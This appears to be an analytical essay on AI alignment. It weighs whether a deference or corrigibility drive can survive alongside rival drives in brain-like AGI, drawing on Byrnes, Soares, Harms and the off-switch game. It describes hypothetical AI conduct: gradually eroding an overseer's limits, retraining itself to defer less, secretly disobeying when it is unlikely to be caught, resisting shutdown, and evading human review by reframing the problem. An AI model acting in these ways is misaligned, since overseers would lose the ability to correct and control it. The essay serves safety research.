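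The desire for bliss refers to a fairly definite state of the world, whereas the desire to behave well refers to norms, which are whatever people currently accept and which the system can influence. The pessimist therefore calls the desire to behave well more "squishy and slippery" than the desire for an outcome.

Byrnes is writing here about norms and virtue in general. Applying the point to deference is an inference, but a plausible one, because a deferential system also takes its standard from what somebody else wants. Suppose the assistant may work for one hour between reviews, and the overseer will grant any extension of up to 5 per cent. The assistant asks honestly each time, and each approved time becomes the baseline for the next request. After 15 extensions it works unsupervised for about two hours, and after 50 for more than eleven. The overseer would have refused eleven hours at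 the start, but the deference drive never penalised a request, because the overseer agreed to every one.

Deference might be easier to shift than a social norm, since only one person or a small team has to change their mind. But an overseer can write down the original limit and check against it a year later, which is much harder to do with a social norm. The danger therefore depends partly on whether the overseer does this.

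Byrnes himself takes a milder view than his pessimist. He concludes that it was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but he still thinks the failure could happen in practice. A designer would have to prevent it by balancing the drives, and nobody knows what the right balance is.

### Whether reflection removes deference

The system might also change its own motives. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), another of Byrnes's essays, describes what he calls the Internal Competition Argument, which holds that when a system with mixed motives reflects on them, its consequentialist preferences will squash the others. The essay presents this as one possible reason to expect advanced AIs to care only about outcomes. Byrnes has not seen a really compelling version of the argument and thinks it is "probably wrong, or at least overstated", though he is a bit uncertain.

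In a version for deference, the assistant might notice that deferring makes it achieve less, and consider retraining itself to defer less. It scores the extra discovery and progress it expects from the change at +10. If its deference assessor responds only to broken orders, and no order forbids the retraining, deference adds nothing to the score and the plan totals +10. The assistant goes ahead, and the next reduction will meet even less resistance. But if the assessor also responds to the thought "I am making myself less willing to defer" and gives it −12, the plan totals −2 and the assistant leaves its motives alone.

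Whether deference survives this reflection depends on whether the assistant cares about its own future deference. Desires about outcomes automatically give an assistant reason to preserve them. An assistant that wants a disease cured has a reason to keep that aim and to give it to any AI it builds to help, since both make a cure more likely. An assistant that only wants to obey today's orders has no similar reason to stay obedient or to make its helper obedient.

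### Harm from innocent steps

In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how a system could escape its restraints without deciding to. The AI in his story designs microscopic machinery and sends experiments to a laboratory run by human operators. Its developers have trained it so thoroughly against deception that it shuts down any thought that might lead to it, so it cannot think about how to keep the operators from reviewing its instructions.

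The AI notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. The delays occur because people check the instructions, but the AI can't follow that line of thought. Its developers have also kept it from remembering the times when operators rejected its work. From the remaining data, it estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that a very long message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years. This looks like an ordinary engineering risk, so it investigates. It finds that the delays also depend on how unfamiliar the instructions are, and that they seem to be related to the operators. Its thoughts then stall because they have come too close to deception.

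Another part of the AI, which restarts stalled work, translates the problem into an abstract network of points and weighted links. Some points represent operators, and the weights represent how carefully each one checks. A brute-force search finds a solution, which is to send about a dozen smaller requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. The AI has found a way around human review, although its internal safeguards flagged no single step as deception. Later, it translates the solution back, discovers that certain thoughts are failing for no reason it can see, and starts repairing the fault.

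Soares argues that deception would in fact help the AI achieve its goals, and that a good general problem-solver is built to find and use helpful facts. Developers can train a system to avoid obviously deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to look at problems from new angles would badly damage its ability to solve them. He also thinks that good behaviour in a young system is weak evidence of how a mature one will behave, because the mature system will have more abstract ways of reaching the same result.

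Something similar could happen in Byrnes's model. A Thought Assessor that has learned to penalise the thought of "evading the overseer" might barely respond to the thought of a network of numbers, because the two have so little in common.

Soares admits that his story is fanciful and far too specific, and he expects real AI thinking to be stranger. Mark Xu, a researcher who read a draft, asked why the AI's nearest unblocked route would be an abstract network and not something more mundane, which Soares accepted was a fair question. The AI in the story also has a trained aversion to particular thoughts but no wish to be honest, so the story is better evidence against a deference drive that works by aversion than against one that makes the system want to cooperate.

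A footnote extends the argument to successor AIs. An AI that finds a task too hard might write another AI to do it and fail to copy its own safeguards. Omitting them is not a deceptive act, so a detector for deception might not respond. A deference drive that registered only disobedience might miss the omission too.

### When the overseer can no longer object

Byrnes's pessimist also suspects that people behave well partly because they might be caught. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, because discovery is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies with no plausible chance of discovery, and the pessimist sees nothing that would then stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward can produce cooperation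 among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another, but it can't make a vastly more powerful system treat people well.

The same weakness could affect a deference drive that depends on the overseer's objections. The assistant gains 7 points from the rival drives by carrying on and loses 8 if the overseer objects, while stopping totals zero. If the overseer notices a secret run with probability p, and only a real objection brings the penalty, the learned value of running it settles around 7 − 8p. That is −0.2 if the overseer notices nine times in ten, but +3 if they notice half the time. As the assistant becomes more capable, it gets better at lowering p.

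A designer could try to make the thought of secret disobedience unpleasant in itself, like the thought of a hidden spider in Byrnes's account of fear. The pessimist doubts that such feelings last without occasional real experiences of approval or of being caught. People can start to behave badly or irrationally when they are isolated or hold unchecked power. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Both sides offer only anecdotes, and human rulers never have the kind of advantage over their subjects that a superintelligence might have over everyone.

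When Byrnes examined his motives more closely, he found that the fear of being caught didn't fully explain his honesty. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing in public when he is confident that he is right. He concludes that some motives to behave well can survive extreme differences in power, but only in a certain kind of setup.

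Byrnes is more pessimistic about building an AGI to be a helpful assistant, the topic in these notes closest to deference. His pessimist argues that an AGI seeking people's immediate approval would flatter them, while one seeking their eventual approval would brainwash them. In Byrnes's own summary, this approach looks worse and harder than building an AGI that wants to find out the truth and share it.

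### The premises that carry the weight

All these arguments assume that the system has lasting desires for results that deference can obstruct. Byrnes accepts this premise, since he strongly expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* agrees that the worry behind Yudkowsky and Soares's book has real force, but denies that safety requires giving AIs long-term aims that people would be happy to see them pursue to the extreme. It presents the danger as less worrying than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. An assistant with only short-term aims would gain little from gradually changing its overseer's standards, though it might still look for a way around an order it has just been given.

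The premise also fits some rival drives better than others. Achievement and sympathy can produce lasting desires about the state of the world. Innate curiosity is easier to redirect, so it is less likely to wear deference down in this way. Approval Reward can produce both a lasting desire for people's good opinion and pride in behaving well.

A rival drive's persistence is not enough to wear deference down, however. A system could pursue a cure for thirty years and defer to its overseers throughout, if its deference lasted as well. The pessimistic case therefore rests more on the claim that deference is short-sighted and applies only to the current order or plan. On this account, that is why fifty small extensions succeed where one large request would fail. Byrnes's optimist replies that a motive about conduct can be forward-looking too.

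Even an assistant with foresight might lose its deference if no motive protected it. It could predict that its overseer would soon approve almost anything, and be content with that, because it wanted only approval. To resist the drift, it would have to care whether the overseer could still judge independently and say no. Arbital allows that the happiness story might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, hid nothing from its programmers and let them edit its goals, though the entry warns against relying on this. The AI in the story has a goal and a growing list of penalties, but no motive to protect deference.

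## The view that deference can hold its own among other drives

Byrnes thinks a system could keep a lasting motive to defer alongside strong desires for results, but he has no design that would reliably produce such a motive. The case rests on argument and on everyday observations of people, who can pursue an ambition for decades while also caring how they behave.

### Outcomes and conduct

*Consequentialism & corrigibility* (Byrnes, 2021) begins with a standard argument about rational choice. A restaurant customer pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, and another to go back to pineapple. The customer can keep swapping indefinitely, losing money each time. Yudkowsky had used the example to argue that an agent with preferences about the future state of the world should act as if it were maximising a consistent score, because otherwise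 it wastes resources by its own standards.

Byrnes points out that this argument assumes the customer cares which pizza they end up with. A customer might instead enjoy making the waiter run back and forth, and be paying a little for the entertainment. The AI researcher Rohin Shah had made the general point in 2018 that if an agent's preferences can concern the whole course of events, any behaviour could be the best way to satisfy them. A rational agent can therefore care about stopping when told as well as about results.

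Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people switch it off or change its goals. It should also repair its off switch if the switch breaks, and it shouldn't press the switch itself or persuade anyone else to. Researchers have found it difficult to get all this behavior from preferences about the future state of the world. For example, an AI designed to want whatever future its overseer would want might resist being switched off, kill the overseer, take their brain apart to find out exactly what they wanted, and then bring that about.

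Byrnes suggests giving the AI a mixture of preferences instead. His deliberately simple example is an AI that makes paperclips. It judges how well each plan fits two concepts, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", then combines the two judgements and picks a plan that does well on both.

The second concept, "remain in control", covers the whole period, whereas "the humans will ultimately wind up in control" would describe only the end state. Under the latter wording, the research assistant from the earlier examples could lock its overseer out of the laboratory for an afternoon, finish the forbidden experiment, and hand back the keys. A more powerful system could take control of the world for a century and then return it. Both plans fit "remain in control" badly. Byrnes notes that people use concepts that cover a whole period all the time. "Going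 to the football game", for example, includes the trip and the match as well as how things stand afterwards. He expects AGIs to be able to learn similar concepts.

The AI's choice also depends on the rule for combining the judgements. Suppose one plan scores 10 for paperclips and 2 for human control, while another scores 5 and 6. Their simple averages are 6 and 5.5, so an AI using that rule would choose the first plan, which mostly removes people from control. It would reject that plan if the designer also required a score of at least 5 for control. Byrnes does not specify the rule. In a brain-like system, where every drive feeds into a single valence, the designer would presumably have to write any such minimum into the Steering Subsystem.

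An AI that prefers human control would also have a reason not to remove that preference or build a successor without it, although Byrnes admits that the AI could still do either by accident.

The mixture also has a drawback, since an AI that cares only about paperclips will make more of them than one with other motives too. Byrnes accepts this, but he thinks a mixed system could still invent technologies and carry out long-term plans, as people with mixed motives have done. A commenter suggested that a safe AI should have no preferences about the outside world at all. Byrnes doubts that such an AI could do original research, and he expects somebody else to build a more dangerous one that could.

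Byrnes says less about how the system would learn the concept of human control, or what would happen when the concept no longer clearly applied. The system might detect that a plan involved such a situation, then rate the plan lower or ask a human. Byrnes calls this a hard and open question, though he knows of no argument that it makes the whole approach unworkable.

### What the concept of control has to include

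One commenter objected that earlier formal work had never been limited to preferences about future states. A paper on "indifference" methods, which try to remove an AI's incentive to influence whether people shut it down, had defined reward over whole histories. An early paper on corrigibility had defined utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which were the complete history of its three-step scenario.

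Byrnes conceded the point, admitted that he hadn't read the indifference paper, and corrected his essay. But he still thought that Yudkowsky and Soares expected powerful AGIs to care purely about long-term results, and that they had not pictured a system that cared partly about other things and was only modestly less powerful. He based this on their writing and had not asked them. His proposal is still distinctive in using a learned concept of control instead of a formula that the designer writes out in full.

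Another commenter argued that preferences about histories can still go wrong. Suppose an AI dislikes any history in which someone presses the off switch and it keeps running. It could avoid all such histories by manipulating its overseer into never pressing the switch. People want the AI to shut down *if* they choose to press the switch, which depends on what would happen as well as what does happen. Byrnes answered that the concept he had in mind would include causes and hypothetical choices, so manipulating the overseer would count against a plan. However, this answer depends even more on the learned concept, which he does not know how to secure.

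As a third objection, the commenter argued that if a plan has to pass an internal test for corrigibility, fooling the test becomes one more thing a successful plan must do. Byrnes replied with the example of Sally, who is trying to save the rainforest. She judges plans by her own concept of saving it and her own understanding of what each plan would do, so she would refuse a machine that would make her falsely believe she had succeeded. On this view, a system that really wanted its overseer to stay in control would not want to fool itself about whether the overseer was in control.

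But people who sincerely share a goal may disagree about what counts as achieving it. Byrnes imagines asking Sally and her colleague Ahmed whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving the rainforest. They might disagree, and each might then strongly oppose something the other did for the cause. Likewise, an assistant could sincerely want to leave its overseer in control and still do something the overseer regards as taking over.

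### The imagined approver

In March 2026, Byrnes described how a motive about conduct could work in a brain. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, he tries to rescue Christiano's idea that an AI could be motivated to do only what its human supervisors would want it to do. Christiano had also proposed building such an AI with training methods known as iterated distillation and amplification (IDA). Byrnes doubts that those methods would work very well, but thinks the idea may work without them.

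He starts from a 2018 essay by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, which begins with a simpler problem. An AI that tries to maximise the number its goal function will produce could do so by editing the function. If the research assistant rewrote its measure of achievement to always read 100, the new measure would rate that plan at 100, but the current measure would rate it close to zero because it completes no research. An agent that judges changes to its goals by its current goals therefore has no reason to make this edit.

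Demski saw the same pattern in Christiano's proposal. An AI that tries to maximise a human's eventual verdict has a reason to deceive or brainwash that human. If the AI instead uses the human's current judgment of the plan, a plan to brainwash them scores badly. In both cases, the evaluator that the AI might corrupt judges the plan before any corruption takes place.

No human could really do this job. Byrnes notes that even one person going about their day considers several plans a second, and that an AI's plans might be unreadable to anyone else. The system therefore needs to learn an internal substitute for the human. He believes ordinary pride gives people something like this substitute.

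His example is Alex, who is proud of being honest and greatly admires Hugh. Hugh thinks honesty is good and dishonesty is bad, though it is enough for Alex to believe that he does. Alex would love Hugh's approval, and he might well get it by tricking Hugh into thinking that Alex is honest. But as Alex considers this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. Approval Reward makes that imagined reaction unpleasant, so the plan seems bad to Alex and he drops it.

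Suppose the prospect of Hugh's real approval adds 6 points to the plan, and the imagined disapproval subtracts 9. The total is −3, so Alex stays honest even if he is certain the trick would succeed. To apply the example to an AI, Byrnes suggests replacing Alex with the system, Hugh with its supervisor, and honesty with a broader set of traits that includes loyalty and obedience.

This may answer the worry that a powerful system would disobey whenever it could avoid being noticed. In the earlier example, a secret experiment was worth 7 − 8p, where p was the chance that the overseer noticed. If the penalty comes from the imagined overseer, it no longer depends on p, and the plan is worth 7 − 8 = −1 however well the assistant hides it.

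Some evidence from human behavior suggests that imagined approval can motivate people without real supervision. Byrnes observes that people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, whom they could not hope to deceive or brainwash. In the comments, he adds that some people act on their self-image even when they are confident nobody will find out, or that those they care about most will despise them for it. He thinks such motives develop from a lifetime of real approval but differ from planning to win more of it.

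However, the imagined approver's disapproval doesn't always rule out a plan. Byrnes says in a footnote that Alex might still trick Hugh if other considerations outweighed his dislike of the plan. In the numerical example, a job offer worth 4 points would be enough to raise the total from −3 to +1. The mechanism lets deference influence a decision as it is made, but doesn't guarantee that this influence will be strong enough to change the outcome.

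It is also limited by what the imagined person understands. In Byrnes's example, an AI trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". Its supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means, so an accurate imitation of the supervisor doesn't either. If the imitation has no reaction, the AI's other drives will determine whether it goes ahead. One commenter suggested rewarding the AI for explaining its plans until the imitation could follow them, which might help when such an explanation is possible.

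The system might also learn to imagine the wrong reaction. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes points out that the times Hugh approves of an AI might not all involve honesty, but they all involve him expressing approval. How honest the AI *seems* also affects what Hugh does next, so a learner that predicts his reactions will probably find it easier to learn "coming across as honest" than honesty. An AI that learned this would have an ordinary desire for status, and would lie to satisfy it. Similarly, an assistant might learn to come across as obedient.

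Byrnes therefore has more hope for pride that begins with something the learner enjoys for its own sake. He explains his own honesty partly by his strong dislike of being confused. Because he enjoys understanding things, he came to admire clear, truthful people, and then to take pride in being like them. This route might produce an honest AI, but how it would produce a deferential one is less obvious. A designer would need some simple innate pleasure that leads a system to admire deference, and Byrnes does not suggest one.

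Another commenter asked what would correct imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good, since there seemed to be no feedback loop to do so. Byrnes replied that he had no plan for aligning an AGI and that the post didn't offer one. He was studying what human brains can do, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds before building an aeroplane that looked nothing like a bird. That is a fair defence of the post's purpose, but it doesn't answer the question. Real approval could correct the imagined overseer, but if an AI had learned to win that approval by deception, more approval would make the error worse.

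### Whether the system would resist slow erosion

The imagined approver judges one plan at a time, which might not protect an overseer whose standards shift a little with each request. The optimist in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* sees no reason to assume that a motive about conduct must be stupid or short-sighted. A capable system could notice that its behaviour was gradually changing people's judgement, and if it thought that was bad, it would have a reason to stop.

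The optimist also thinks the drift of human culture is a poor comparison, because no one is in charge of culture, whereas a single superintelligence could look ahead and act on what it foresaw.

Suppose the assistant that won 50 small extensions to its unsupervised time thinks about the whole series and recognises that the overseer would have refused the total at the start. If the thought scores +6 for achievement and −9 for deference, the assistant stops asking. But if deference contributes only −4, it carries on. When the assistant considers the whole series, it sees the full benefit as well as the erosion, so foresight alone does not determine whether it stops.

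The assistant also has to think about how its limits have changed, because in Byrnes's model a drive affects only the thoughts that the planner produces. An assistant absorbed in its research may have little reason to look back at those changes. Foresight gives it the ability to do so, but it would need a further motive, or a question from the overseer, to use that ability here.

The pessimist also accuses the optimist of being inconsistent. The optimist says motives about conduct are safe because they do not aim at distant results, yet expects them to protect the distant future. The optimist answers that Approval Reward produces desires about both conduct and distant results. An AGI could see its life as a story in which it is cooperative now and also helps to bring about a good future. The pessimist objects that the two aims will still conflict at times, and that nothing guarantees the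 AGI will care enough about the future when they do. The optimist accepts that there is no guarantee and claims only that the plan might work.

### The middle-range argument

The optimist then makes a stronger claim about Sympathy Reward, arguing that there should be a range of strengths at which it does something important without overriding the AGI's other motives. The optimist expects such a range because an extremely strong drive would override those motives and make the AGI pursue human pleasure ruthlessly, while an extremely weak one would do nothing. The pessimist calls this "not an airtight argument" but more or less accepts it, adding that it helps little if nobody knows the right setting.

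The same reasoning could apply to any drive that competes with deference. Suppose the research assistant can override its overseer, do permitted work, or wait. Overriding the overseer earns 7 points from the rival drives but loses 8 from the deference drive. Permitted work earns 2 points and loses 1 for effort. Waiting scores zero. If the designer multiplies the strength of the rival drives by *s*, the totals are as follows.

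| Rival strength (*s*) | Override: 7*s* − 8 | Permitted work: 2*s* − 1 | Wait | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −5.9 | −0.4 | 0 | Wait |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | Permitted work |
| 2 | +6 | +3 | 0 | Override |

Here the argument works. The assistant does useful work and respects its overseer at any strength between 0.5 and 1.4.

But the two extremes do not guarantee that such a range exists. Suppose the permitted work is harder and carries an effort penalty of 3 points. A very weak rival drive still leaves the assistant idle, and a very strong one still makes it override its overseer. As the drive gets stronger, however, the assistant switches directly from waiting to overriding, at a strength of about 1.14. It never chooses the permitted work, because the drive becomes strong enough to defeat deference before it is strong enough to overcome the effort penalty. The range exists only if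 the drive reaches these two thresholds in the opposite order.

Even where a safe range exists, it may move. In the example with easier work, if the assistant becomes capable enough to get twice as much out of both overriding and permitted work, while the penalty and the effort stay the same, the safe range becomes 0.25 to 0.7. A strength of 1, which was comfortably safe before, now makes the assistant override its overseer, because overriding scores 6 points and permitted work scores 3. A designer who had carefully tested the weaker system would therefore have chosen the wrong setting for the stronger one. The penalty would have to grow too, or the designer would have to weaken the rival drives in time.

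People provide better evidence than the two extremes. Byrnes applies the same idea to an AGI that would advise humanity on the dangers of superintelligence. If it cared too much about the future, it would escape and act on its own, and if it cared too little, it would not focus on what was important. He tentatively believes that a balance is possible because some humans seem to have found one. The optimist likewise notes that normal people feel sympathy but would not force others into machines that simulate a pleasant life. The pessimist accepts this for the short term but suspects that humanity may end up somewhere similar in the long run.

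These examples show that at least one kind of learner can have both sorts of motive, but not that the balance would last if the learner became much more capable. A commenter on *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* suggested that some people may do good partly because their intelligence is limited. The commenter added that a designer could not safely depend on such a limit, because somebody else would copy the design and remove the limit. Byrnes agrees that the human example needs many caveats, but thinks part of the argument still holds, since an AGI could be modelled on the people who make things better rather than on humanity as a whole.

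## The view that the clash should be designed out

A designer who sets deference against other drives has to find a safe balance and keep it safe as the system becomes more capable. Some researchers would rather avoid the need for a balance. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make deference the system's only goal. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have shown how deference could follow from a system's uncertainty about what people want. Byrnes leans towards a different drive, pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it. All three ideas rest on argument, and the Berkeley one also has a small mathematical model, but nobody has tried any of them in a brain-like learner.

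### Deference as the only goal

In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) describe Harms's proposal of the same name (CAST), an AI whose one overriding aim is to keep a particular person or group able to understand, correct and control it. The AI would accept shutdown and changes to its goals, explain its reasoning, point out its own faults, and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible.

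The agent would also do useful work, because instructions are one of the ways an overseer corrects it. In the paper's example, an overseer tells the agent to draw cats. Ignoring the instruction would reduce the overseer's power to correct the agent, even if cat pictures seem unrelated to that power. So the agent checks for side effects, starts drawing, and asks whether there is a way to use fewer art supplies.

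CAST would make the stop order easy to follow for the research assistant from the earlier examples. With deference as the only reward, carrying on scores −8 and stopping scores +3. The assistant would have been running the experiment only because the overseer wanted it done, so it would have no reason of its own to finish.

Harms thinks mixing deference with other goals is a mistake, a view that conflicts with Byrnes's example of a paperclip-making AI that also wants humans to remain in control. He imagines an AI that cares 60 per cent about paperclips and 40 per cent about staples. It might make only paperclips for now, but it wouldn't erase its interest in staples, in case they turned out to be easier to get. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect that goal. If designers trained an AI to be equally ethical and corrigible, and it learned a slightly wrong idea of ethics, it could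 have a reason to hide the mistake from the people who would fix it.

An AI that only wanted to be correctable would have no such reason. If its training had gone slightly wrong, it should still let people repair it, and it might even help. Potham and Harms call this an attractor basin, because an AI that narrowly missed the target would tend to move towards it. Harms is less sure how a system with mixed goals would behave. He grants that it depends on the weight of each goal and on the system's abilities, so his disagreement with Byrnes is partly about how likely a bad outcome is. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) is more optimistic about other goals than either of them. It claims that designers can convert nearly any goal into a version that accepts correction, with no loss of performance.

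### A learner that starts with nothing

Potham and Harms write about foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which learn from huge collections of human text. A brain-like system would start out knowing almost nothing, and it may need curiosity to become competent at all. If so, its deference drive would compete with curiosity from the beginning.

In an online exchange with Byrnes, one commenter argued that such a rival is almost unavoidable. The real world doesn't give out a score the way an Atari game does. Hunger and thirst produce rewards, but an animal can satisfy them quickly, so they can't train a whole brain. The commenter thought most human learning comes from curiosity and a drive for empowerment, meaning the power to affect what happens next. Empowerment, the commenter suggested, could explain why children play, why people learn the value of money so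 fast, and why they want status.

The mathematical definition of empowerment is based on the mutual information between a learner's actions and the later state of the world. In simple cases, it depends on how many outcomes the learner can choose between. A robot facing four doors, each leading to a different room, has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the overseer locks two of the doors, that falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, and if the overseer switches the robot off, it falls to zero. An empowerment drive would therefore give the learner a reason to resist almost any restriction, while curiosity gives it a reason to resist only those that hinder learning.

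Byrnes doubted that a separate empowerment drive was necessary, because a curious system would discover that influence is useful. But he accepted that a young system probably needs innate curiosity, and a deference drive probably couldn't replace it. A young system would earn little deference reward until it could recognise and respond to a correction, and it would need a reason to explore before it could learn to do that.

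One answer is that a deferential system can pursue knowledge as a means of helping its overseer. Potham and Harms describe an agent that doesn't speak English and an overseer who does. The agent reasons that the overseer could correct it more easily with words. It weighs this against the energy and attention that studying would take and the small risk that knowing English is a flaw nobody could reverse. It then studies when it has energy to spare, tells the overseer what it is doing, and offers to try to forget the language if this was a mistake. This curiosity wouldn't compete with deference, because the agent would have no reason to continue once studying stopped helping the overseer.

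But an agent that can think all this through is already quite competent, so the example explains how a mature system could do without innate curiosity but not how an infant one could. In Harms's own outline of the training, the model first learns to predict a large collection of text or video, and the designers add corrigibility afterwards. People choose the material, so the model needs no drive to seek it out. This training might give a brain-like system part of its world-model. In Byrnes's account, though, valence also determines which thoughts the system keeps, so a learner with no interest in anything might not think about the material for long.

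Alternatively, the designer could include a curiosity reward during a supervised childhood and then switch it off. Byrnes's theory gives some reason to think this would work, since a desire fades once rewards no longer support it. A taste for novelty would eventually survive only where novelty helped the overseer. But during childhood the system would have the kind of mixed goals that Harms warns about, and it might not want to lose its curiosity. The designer would have to remove the reward while the system was still too weak to prevent it.

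### Harms's own warnings

In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms called his plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow AI development. At that point, almost nobody had done experimental work on the plan. Potham and Harms propose experiments, including tests of whether corrigibility survives as models grow from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (their adjustable numbers), but they report no results.

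One danger is that the overseer may give harmful orders, since a purely deferential AI has no morals of its own. If the overseer told it to build a biological weapon, it would check repeatedly that they understood the consequences, then build it. The training examples in Potham and Harms count it as a failure if the agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. CAST would therefore remove Sympathy Reward along with the other rewards that compete with deference, although sympathy might have made the system refuse such an order. Potham and Harms want certified overseers, audits, and technical limits that hold whatever the overseer commands. Such limits would block some of the overseer's orders, so they could not come from the system's single goal of deference.

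Harms has also withdrawn a formula he had proposed for what the AI should maximise. It measured people's power as the difference between how well things turn out, by their standards, when they act on their own values and when they act on random ones. If those results are worth 10 and 2, the power is 8. The AI could raise that number by improving the first result or by ruining the second. Lowering the second to −100 would raise the power to 110. Because of how Harms had set up the comparison, the AI would have reason to ruin ordinary life, in which people's actions match their values. None of the researchers who had read his work seem to have noticed the flaw.

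The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen persuaded Harms that the attractor basin is misleading as well. Two systems might be almost equally willing to accept correction but have very different internal designs, so a small improvement in behaviour could require building an almost entirely new mind. Harms also now expects overseers to run out of visible faults long before the system is safe, and then not to know whether it is safe.

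He still considers corrigibility a better target than the whole of human values, because people might be able to recover from a near miss. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen doubted that attempting CAST would make superintelligent AI behave better on an early enough try. The pessimist in Byrnes's *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* doesn't see how the basin would apply to a brain-like AGI at all.

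### Deference from uncertainty

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that has no drive to defer and wants only what a particular human wants. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much the human would value it. It can take the action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

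Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot does not disable the off switch because waiting for the human's decision is worth 4 points more than acting without it.

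More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action and E stands for the average over what the robot believes, the gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative if the human always decides correctly. In a system with this motive, curiosity and achievement would not be valuable in themselves. A discovery would matter only to the extent that people wanted it, so the research assistant would gain nothing by continuing an experiment that they had good reason to stop.

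However, the gain depends on the robot's doubt. In this table, p is the probability the robot gives to the action being good.

| p | Act | Wait | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot gains nothing by waiting if it is certain. If the delay from asking lost it even half a point, it would stop asking once p rose above 0.95.

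Human error reduces the gain further. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 10p − 10e, while acting is worth 20p − 10. When p is at least 0.5, waiting is better only if e is smaller than 1 − p, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. The robot therefore defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. At p = 0.6, it still defers to a human who is wrong almost 40 per cent of the time, but at p = 0.99 the human has to be right more than 99 per cent of the time. As the robot becomes more capable, fewer overseers will meet that standard.

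### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's objection to this approach is what Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is uncertain about its goal has a reason to accept shutdown because its overseers know something about that goal that it doesn't. But the AI could also get that information by studying them. Once it has learned everything it can from people, it learns nothing new from their decisions and has no further reason to defer.

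Waiting can be worth no more than acting even when the robot is uncertain. Suppose p stays at 0.6 and the human knows no more than the robot. The human would then allow the action for the same reason the robot would take it, so waiting and acting are both worth 2 points.

When a brain-like system's curiosity drive leads it to learn about its overseer, it reduces the uncertainty that its deference depends on. The more eagerly the system learns what people want, the sooner it might stop deferring to them.

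Defenders of the approach reply that a system that had really learned what people want would be right to overrule a mistaken order. On this view, the danger is that the system becomes confident in a false idea of what people want. Designers could guard against this by starting the system with a very wide range of possible human preferences, so that the true ones are included and the system can learn them from evidence.

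Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a family of models in which a human knows the reward and a machine has to infer it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed cases where programmers' errors in specifying the possible rewards removed the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

Suppose the research assistant's programmers allowed for people valuing results, speed or low cost, but forgot about pollution. The overseer sees waste from the experiment leaking into a river and orders the assistant to stop. The assistant's model doesn't allow for people caring about pollution, so it treats the order as a human error and carries on. The overseer most needs to be able to stop a system when its model is wrong, but a wrong model may also keep the system from understanding why it should stop.

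Carey argued for systems whose obedience to shutdown commands depends only on something like a small module that people can verify, though he also found problems with simple versions of this. In a brain-like AGI, the natural place for such a module would be the Steering Subsystem. But a fixed rule there that rewarded stopping on command would be a deference drive, and it would compete with the other drives.

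It is also unclear how to give a brain-like learner the robot's motive. The robot starts with the goal of doing whatever the human wants, whereas a brain-like system starts with rewards and forms its goals later. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says he doesn't know how to give such a system a driving aim that is complicated and described in ordinary language, such as what people would want if they knew more.

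### Two routes to pride

Byrnes's favourite option is to build an AGI that cares about the truth more than about pleasing or obeying anyone. He offers this as a way to avoid both the flattery that comes from seeking immediate approval and the brainwashing that comes from seeking eventual approval. If a company asked a flattering AGI for a plan to protect the world from a dangerous superintelligence, the AGI would offer one that sounds good. Byrnes notes that experts on AI safety constantly disagree about which plans would work, so people can clearly believe in plans that wouldn't.

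Pride in being helpful would not solve the problem either. Most people don't think of someone as kind or helpful if they keep arguing when everyone else would agree to disagree, so an AGI with an ordinary idea of helpfulness would still tell people what they wanted to hear. A designer could try to make it proud of arguing when it matters, which would make it what Byrnes calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd".

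Byrnes's optimist objects that a flattering AGI could still be useful for tasks that people can check. The pessimist answers that no such task would do enough to prevent a superintelligence disaster. Byrnes's preference therefore depends partly on what he wants the AGI for. Someone who only wanted help with checkable laboratory work would have less reason to share that preference.

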